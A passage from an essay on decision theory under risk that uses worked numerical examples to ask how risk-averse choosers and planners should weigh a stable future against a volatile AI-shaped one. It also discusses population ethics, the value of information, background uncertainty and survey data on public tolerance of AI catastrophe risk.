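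A planner can also override people who all have the same attitude to risk. Suppose a war among AI systems would certainly kill half of humanity at random and leave each survivor with a life worth 100, where death is 0 and the steady order is worth 30 to each person. Everyone has a k of 2. The war is certain to produce an average of 50, so a planner who scores the average chooses war. Each individual faces an even chance of 0 or 100, which scores only 25, so everyone prefers the steady order. The figures are invented, but the conflict can arise whenever a disaster would spare some people and not others. It disappears if everyone shares the same fate, as in extinction.

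### Respecting attitudes at the cost of impartiality

Adding up individual scores avoids overriding everyone, but it has its own drawback. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show this with another Ann and Bob, who both have preferences like those in Allais's examples. The benefit sizes used here, 1 for a small benefit and 10 for a large one, are an added assumption.

| Chance | Policy X: Ann | Policy X: Bob | Policy Y: Ann | Policy Y: Bob |
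|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 98% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At k = 2, Ann scores X at 1 and Y at 0.981, and Bob scores X at 0.001 and Y at 0.0004, so both prefer X.

In every row, however, the two policies produce the same pair of benefits and differ only in who gets which. A policy-maker who doesn't favour Ann over Bob should find the results equally good whatever happens, and so has no reason to prefer X. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that if X imposed some burden on a third person, it would be hard to justify the burden to that person.

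At least one of these four claims must therefore be false: (1) people's preferences about risk reflect what is in their interest; (2) those preferences may follow Buchak's theory; (3) a policy is better if it is in the interest of everyone it affects; and (4) an impartial policy-maker is indifferent between policies with the same chances of the same patterns of benefits. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject the first. On their view, Ann and Bob may be rational to prefer X, but X isn't better for them, so a policy-maker who wants to benefit them can ignore the preference. A critic could instead reject the fourth claim and require impartiality only between people's prospects before the result is known. X and Y give Ann and Bob different prospects, so such a policy-maker could choose X.

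Mogensen uses a case with the same structure against Pettigrew. If the reason for considering people's attitudes is respect for those people, a planner can't ignore a preference they all share about their own lives, so respect requires X. But someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are can't prefer X, since X never produces a better outcome. Mogensen concludes that respect for risk attitudes conflicts with consequentialism, and Pettigrew addresses his argument to consequentialists.

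Pettigrew has answered that the planner must justify to the people affected only the choice of a risk function, not the final decision. On this view, consequentialism determines the values, evidence determines the probabilities, and people's attitudes determine the risk function. Mogensen finds this unconvincing in the case of X and Y. A planner who picked Y could tell Ann and Bob that it does as well as any option by their own risk function, but this would be true under every risk function, so the planner would show no regard for theirs in particular. Pettigrew's answer keeps the theory consistent, but it doesn't show why people who are owed a say in the risk function are owed no say in the choice itself.

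### People who may never exist

Mogensen's main objection concerns choices that affect who will exist. To add up individual scores, a planner needs to know how well each person does in every possible outcome. A person who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so that person's score is undefined, and so is the sum. Pettigrew's method still works, because the total welfare in each outcome is defined, but that method can override everyone's wishes.

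The planner could consider only people who will exist whatever happens. Mogensen finds this reasonable but notes that it makes risk attitudes almost irrelevant to the long-run future. In the choice between the two AI futures, the planner would consider roughly the people now alive. The planner could instead give a missing person a welfare level of 0. Mogensen finds this incredible because someone who doesn't exist has no welfare level, just as they have no height or weight. The running example scores extinction at 0 without relying on this assumption, because an empty world can have a total welfare of 0 without containing billions of people at level 0.

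A more elaborate method is to calculate each person's score assuming a particular population exists, add up the scores within that population, and then apply the risk function across the possible populations. Mogensen rejects this method using an example from Timothy Luke Williamson. The three cases in the table are equally likely, and everyone has a k of 2. Gambles G and H differ only in what happens to Csaba.

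| Case | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba under G | Csaba under H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Never exists | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | Never exists | 1 |

Under G, each case has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, and the gamble scores 6.67. Under H, cases 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the method scores each person's prospects across both cases. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, which scores 2.5, and Csaba's prospect scores 0.25. The sum is 5.25, and combining it with the 4 from case 1 gives H a score of 4.56. The method therefore ranks H below G, even though H differs from G only by adding a person whose life is worth living.

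The problem comes from treating a group of outcomes as a single outcome, which Buchak's theory doesn't allow. Mogensen knows of no method that both respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable answers when it isn't. This doesn't prove that no such method exists, but anyone who appeals to the attitudes of future people needs to show that one does.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise the further difficulty that a choice can also affect what attitudes to risk people will have. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up cautious. The second will certainly have a satisfactory life, and will grow up to love risk. Suppose also that a very happy life is worth 100, a very unhappy one −100 and a satisfactory one 10. With a k of 2, the cautious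 child values the gamble at −50 and favours the later birth. With a k of 0.5, the bold child values it at 41 and favours the earlier one. If the mother uses the attitude of the child she will have, then whichever birth she chooses, she should have chosen the other.

She could instead judge each option by the attitude to risk of the child it produces, which here favours the later birth. But this rule fails in another case, where she will have a child with uncertain prospects wherever she chooses to live. Children grow up cautious in the suburb and bold in the city. A bold child values the same gamble more highly, so the rule favours the city, even though both the good and the bad result are slightly worse there.

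The same method would have odd results if applied to AI. The steady order scores 10 at every k, so the attitudes of people born under it make no difference. If people born in the volatile world grew up fond of risk, with a k of 0.8, that world would score about 24 instead of 15. Their fondness for risk, which the conflict produced, would then count as a reason to start the conflict.

### What the public says it would accept

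We can at least ask people now alive what risks they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. 80% favoured a ten-year delay to advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays.

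Ordinary risk-avoidance can't easily explain the refusal of a 1% risk. Suppose a respondent has 40 years left, cares only about the number of years lived, and would die in a catastrophe. The choice is then between a 99% chance of 60 more years and a certain 40. Refusing the gamble requires a k above 40, far past Buchak's limit of about 2.58. Someone with that k would risk $100 on the coin toss only if winning paid more than $100 trillion.

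The people who refused presumably had other concerns. They may have cared about the other people a catastrophe would kill, or about future generations. They may have doubted that the benefits would arrive, since only 23% of the sample trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. Or they may have objected to anyone imposing such a risk on them, as the consent explanation predicts.

Many people also seem to relax their safety standard when a question mentions a large benefit. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Only half refused the 1% risk of catastrophe, so more than four in ten must have wanted aviation's standard but not refused a risk hundreds of thousands of times larger. The two figures measure different things, so this comparison is only suggestive.

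American polls show a divided public. Public First polled people online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Of those polled, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. Separately, 48% agreed with pausing the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

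Other polls measure worry, which is a poor guide to the risk people would accept, because someone can be very worried about a gamble and still think it better than the alternative. For example, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

These surveys are evidence against assuming consent. A government that accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe on behalf of Australians could not say that nearly everyone would have agreed. But we can't derive a risk function from the answers, because each one reflects a person's beliefs about the odds, the benefits and the people in charge as well as their attitude to risk. To isolate that attitude, a survey would have to keep the outcomes the same and vary only the probabilities. It would also have to include the bleak alternative, a future without power, because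 someone who refuses a 1% risk to an ordinary future might accept a much larger risk to escape that one. Even then, the results would describe only people now alive, and we would still need a moral argument that their attitudes should decide what happens to everyone after them.

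## How delay, new information and background uncertainty change risk-averse choices

The same attitude to risk can favor different choices, depending on when people choose and what else is uncertain. The running example is a single, isolated choice. In practice, people might study the odds first, wait for a better option, or choose without knowing how much value the rest of the world contains.

### Refusing free information

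Suppose a chooser can have a sure 30 or an even chance of 100 or 0. With k = 2, risk-weighted expected utility squares the probability of each gain, so the gamble scores 25 and the chooser takes the 30. Someone then offers a free test of the gamble. Half the time the test gives good news and the chance of winning rises to 60%, and half the time it gives bad news and the chance falls to 40%. After good news the gamble scores 36 and the chooser takes it, while after bad news it scores 16 and the chooser takes the 30.

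Seen from before the test, this plan gives a 30% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 30 and a 20% chance of 0. Its score is

30 × 0.8² + 70 × 0.3² = 25.5,

which is less than the 30 available without the test. The chooser therefore refuses the test, and would pay up to 4.5 to avoid it. An expected utility maximiser never has a reason like this, because acting on free information can't lower the average utility.

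Buchak's defence, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report it, is that free information may be misleading. In this example, there is a 20% chance that good news leads the chooser to take a gamble and lose. The defence fits how the chooser treats more and less accurate tests. If the test moved the odds to 70% or 30%, the plan would score 30.25 and the chooser would accept it. A test too weak to change their choice would do no harm. They refuse only tests for which good news raises the odds to between about 55% and 69%.

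But the chooser also knows that, by their own scoring, no result could leave them worse off. After good news they would have a gamble worth 36 to them, and after bad news they would still have the 30. Refusing to find out conflicts with the reasoning behind Savage's sure-thing principle, so Buchak's defence will not satisfy anyone who finds that principle compelling.

The same thing can happen with research on AI. Suppose a free study would reveal whether the pessimistic or the optimistic odds for the volatile world are right, and the chooser thinks each equally likely. For an expected utility maximiser, the study raises the value of the choice from 15 to 22, because they would take the steady order after a pessimistic result. A chooser with k = 2 would enter the volatile world after an optimistic result, since that world would then score 10.3 against the steady order's 10. Before the study,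 however, the plan of following its result scores only 6.3, so this chooser would rather take the steady order without seeing the result.

Only people with a k between about 1.6 and 2.0 refuse the study. Less cautious people welcome it, and more cautious people would take the steady order whatever it found.

The problem also depends on how the chooser plans ahead. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares several rules for this. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will want later and take that into account now, which is why they refuse the study. Resolute choosers pick the best plan at the start and stick to it. A resolute chooser with k = 2 could safely read the study, but only by ignoring good news that they would otherwise act on.

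### Refusing to wait for a new option

A cautious chooser can also turn down the chance of gaining a new ability. In a deliberately unrealistic case from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, humanity decides the fate of two planets, its own and one nearby where a civilisation will otherwise emerge. There is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that all become dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. At k = 2 the gamble on one planet scores

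−100 + 200 × 0.7² = −2,

so the chooser prefers extinction to running it.

Humanity can die out now and do nothing about the other planet, or it can wait to see whether a new technology lets it reach that planet and prevent civilisation there too before dying out itself. The technology has an even chance of working.

| Total value | Extinction now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| −100 (the other planet is a dystopia) | 30% | 15% |
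| 0 (both planets are extinct) | 0% | 50% |
| 100 (the other planet is a utopia) | 70% | 35% |
| Score at k = 2 | −2 | −15.5 |

Waiting offers an even chance of preventing a gamble that the chooser considers worse than nothing, yet it scores much lower than the gamble itself, because the weight on an outcome depends on its rank as well as its probability. Waiting halves the chances of both utopia and dystopia, but the weight on dystopia falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28, while the weight on utopia falls from 0.49 to about 0.12. The chooser would wait only if the technology had a better than 96.6% chance of working.

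Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find this harder to excuse than refusing information, because a new ability can't mislead anyone. They leave open whether it is a strong reason to reject Buchak's theory. Resolute choice would again remove the harm, since humanity could wait and then decline to use the technology, but waiting would achieve nothing.

They also use the case to separate concern about risk from concern about suffering. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that anyone who really took in all the suffering on Earth would annihilate the planet, and others like it, if they could. Someone with that aim has a reason to delay extinction until they can reach the other planets. Someone who wants extinction only because they dislike the gamble may have no such reason.

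The effect depends on the odds, so it isn't a general argument against waiting. Suppose people in the volatile world had an even chance of later being able to replace it with an outcome worth 0. At k = 2, this would raise the volatile world's score from −5.75 to −3.9, so the chooser would welcome the possibility. It would make recovery less likely, but the chooser already gave recovery so little weight that they would lose little.

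### Uncertainty about everything else

Most of the value in the world doesn't depend on any one choice. Nobody knows how much of it there is, because that would require knowing how many beings have ever lived, how well they lived, and what is happening in distant galaxies. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that this uncertainty can change what a cautious person should do.

Suppose someone with k = 2 must choose between a sure gain of 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. With nothing else at stake, they take the sure gain, because the gamble scores 0.75. Now suppose there is also a background value that is independent of the choice and of the gamble's outcome. It follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. A number called the scale sets the distribution's width, and half of the probability lies within about 0.7 times the scale from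 the peak. The table gives the chance that the gain plus the background value reaches various totals.

| Total of at least | Sure gain, scale 10 | Gamble, scale 10 | Sure gain, scale 1 | Gamble, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 66.5% | 67.8% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| 0 | 54.8% | 56.5% | 81.6% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 40.9% | 43.5% | 6.8% | 26.2% |

At scale 10, the gamble is more likely than the sure gain to reach any given total, including totals not in the table. It therefore stochastically dominates the sure gain, so under Buchak's theory everyone should take it, whatever their k. At scale 1, the sure gain is more likely to reach the lower totals, so neither option dominates. A person with k = 2 still takes the gamble, by 0.34 to 0.25, but a sufficiently cautious person doesn't. The gamble starts to dominate at a scale of about 2.1.

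This follows from comparing the two options for any target total. The gamble yields 2 more than the sure gain if it wins and 1 less if it loses. Winning matters if the total with the sure gain would have fallen short by up to 2, and losing matters if that total would have met the target with less than 1 to spare. When the background is very wide, its probability density hardly changes across these three units, so that total is almost twice as likely to be in the range where winning helps as in the range where losing hurts.

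Tarsney proves that the same happens whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, provided the background is wide enough and has heavy enough tails, meaning that extreme values don't become rare too quickly. The Laplace distribution's tails are just heavy enough. A bell curve's are too light because its probability falls faster and faster away from the centre, so the sure gain is always slightly more likely to exceed some extremely low totals.

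Tarsney gives three reasons to think that uncertainty about the total value in the universe has heavy tails. First, with thin tails, a person would have to be enormously more confident in one vast total than in a slightly larger one, without any evidence to tell them apart. Second, cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe. Third, someone who thinks that a heavy-tailed theory might be true will have heavy tails in their overall beliefs, because that theory accounts for most of the probability of extreme values. Tarsney also thinks the distribution should be wide, with its middle half spanning the value of at least a billion human lives. An infinite universe would need different methods, which Tarsney mostly sets aside.

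Tarsney defends the seemingly absurd idea that strangers in other galaxies could affect whether a person on Earth should take a risk. In Tarsney's example, Methuselah is the only sentient being in the universe and can have either 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then Methuselah learns that a box will add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000. (A negative total means unhappy years.) The sure option now gives only a 50% chance of at least 100 happy years, while the gamble gives about 50.2%. The gamble also gives a better chance of reaching any other total, so Methuselah no longer has a good reason to refuse it. For a person who cares equally about everyone's welfare, uncertainty about distant strangers' welfare plays the same role as the box.

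A known amount of past happiness makes no difference under risk-weighted expected utility, as the earlier case of the ancient Egyptians showed. Uncertainty about how happy they were can make a difference, but only by strengthening the case for the gamble, which has the higher expected value.

### Small chances of enormous benefits

Background uncertainty has much less effect on long shots. Tarsney considers an action with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance p of saving two lives, when the background is 95% likely to lie within 500 lives of zero. The action has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives instead, the action has a higher expected value if p is above 0.025%, but it dominates doing nothing only if p is above about 0.3%, twelve times as high.

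When the possible benefit is already astronomical, making it larger hardly strengthens the case for the gamble. The chance of success has to exceed roughly the value of the sure alternative divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. Suppose a funder can either save 100 lives for certain or reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion. If the middle half of the background spans much more than 100 billion lives, reducing the risk probably dominates. If the funder can reduce the risk by only one in 10^30, they may reasonably save the 100 lives.

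This bears on Pettigrew's case for an earlier extinction, in which a cautious donor would rather do nothing than fund work to prevent extinction. With an independent Laplace background, funding that work dominates doing nothing once the scale exceeds about 2 × 10^18 units, roughly a fifth of the value Pettigrew gives to a long and happy future. That is far above Tarsney's minimum, but a donor who thinks other civilisations may have futures as large as humanity's could easily be that uncertain. Pettigrew's argument would then fail for that donor at every k, even though the donor's values and probabilities hadn't changed.

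### Improving the world or making a difference

Some donors care less about how well the world goes overall than about how much difference their own money makes. Buchak points out that this amounts to treating the rest of the world as certain, since doing nothing always makes a difference of zero. Background uncertainty then has no effect on their choices, and if they are risk-averse, they can favor the opposite option from a risk-averse donor who wants the world to go well.

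The earlier comparison between malaria nets and "existential insurance" shows this. The nets had an 80% chance of adding 1.25 units, and the insurance had a 1% chance of adding 100. In the table, the donor's k is 2.

| What the donor is cautious about | Malaria nets | Existential insurance |
|---|---|---|
| How well the world goes | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| How much difference the donation makes | 0.80 | 0.01 |

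Insurance appeals to a donor who fears a bad world, but not to one who fears wasting money, because it will probably achieve nothing. Someone who calls bed nets the less risky choice may be thinking of the risk of wasting money.

The fear of making no difference is understandable, but it is hard to defend as concern for other people. In the example with a background of scale 10, a donor with this fear and a k of 2 still prefers the sure gain to the gamble, even though the gamble gives the world a better chance of reaching any given total. The people the donor wants to help have no reason to share that preference.

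Cautious people who look only at the difference they make would also accept whichever of the two futures was already on its way. Suppose the steady bleak order will arrive unless they act. Entering the volatile world instead would make a difference of 90 if humanity recovers, −10 if it dies out and −110 if it suffers. At k = 2 that scores −15.75, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing, so they let the steady order arrive. If the volatile world will arrive unless they act, choosing the steady order reverses the signs of those differences, to −90, 10 and 110. That scores −25.75, so they let the volatile world arrive.

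### Many choices in a row

A person's own later choices are another source of background uncertainty. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has used them to argue that Buchak's theory offers no real alternative to maximising expected value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, likewise argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value throughout a long series of choices. If the series as a whole should guide them, they should also maximise expected value in each choice.

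Wilkinson illustrates the argument with a donor who can spend $50 either to cure one person of blindness for certain or to take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. At k = 2, the gamble scores only about 0.01, against 1 for the certain cure. If the donor takes the gamble many times, however, the average number of people cured per donation tends towards 1.01, so a resolute donor who expects to make enough donations should choose the gamble every time.

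After 10,000 long shots, the donor with k = 2 still prefers the certain cures, by 10,000 to about 9,530. The long shots become the better plan only after about 320,000 donations, which would cost $16 million. A large foundation might spend that much, but few individuals could. For a donor with a concave utility function, Wilkinson finds that the long shots become better after more than 2,540 donations if utility is the square root of the number of people cured, and after about 5,060 with a form of log utility. With exponential utility, no number of donations is enough, because past and future gains never change the donor's attitude to the next gamble.

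The choices don't have to be identical. Wilkinson proves that enough other risky decisions in the future will usually have the same effect. But two options with the same expected value never become equal for a risk-averse person, and for any fixed number of later choices, high enough stakes will still make that person cautious. Under sophisticated choice, the person also becomes cautious again near the end of the series, when few decisions remain. Thoma thinks a theory offers little if it agrees with expected value on all small gambles. Wilkinson replies, more convincingly, that a moral theory most needs to get the rare decisions with the highest stakes right.

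The argument also assumes that gains and losses add up over time. Extinction breaks this assumption because it ends the series of gambles. A government that accepted a 1% risk of extinction 100 times would have only a 37% chance of surviving, so repeating such a gamble does not make it safer.

### A choice that fixes the whole future

These results are most useful to funders who shift small probabilities, because each of their decisions is small compared with everything else that might happen. The choice between the two AI futures is much larger, and Buchak notes that risk aversion affects choices as much as usual when an intervention is big enough to far outweigh the uncertainty around it.

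An independent Laplace background would need a scale of about 222 for the volatile world to dominate the steady order's sure 10. The middle half of that background distribution would span about three times the distance between extinction and flourishing. A person with k = 2 would switch to the volatile world at a smaller scale, about 106. Ordinary decisions could hardly supply that much uncertainty. It would take about 15,000 later coin tosses, each winning or losing a hundredth of the distance between extinction and flourishing, to make the same person switch.

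Whether a cautious person should enter the volatile world depends on how much of the universe they care about. Someone who counts every civilisation equally, and thinks there may be a great many, could have background uncertainty far wider than 222. If so, they should enter however cautious they are. But a person who cares only about humanity has no such background uncertainty, because the choice settles almost everything that matters to them.

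With exponential utility, an independent background never changes the ranking of two options as long as they can be ranked at all. But if the scale of a Laplace background reaches 1/a, the expected utility of every option becomes minus infinity. For a = 0.0045, the level at which the exponential chooser began refusing the volatile world, this happens at the same scale of about 222. The chooser then needs dominance as an extra rule to make any choice.

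In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence supports a probability distribution for the value of humanity's future with tails so heavy that its expected value is undefined. The running example avoids this problem by allowing only three outcomes for the volatile world, but in a more realistic model it might be impossible to say which future has the higher expected value.

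Even for a person who cares about the whole universe, the background may not be independent of humanity's gamble. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's two planets always share a fate, and something similar might be true of AI if powerful systems are equally hard to control everywhere. In the extreme case, the rest of the universe would do well when humanity's gamble succeeded and badly when it failed. The background would then add the same amount to the score of both options, and a person with k = 2 would still prefer the steady order by 15.75.
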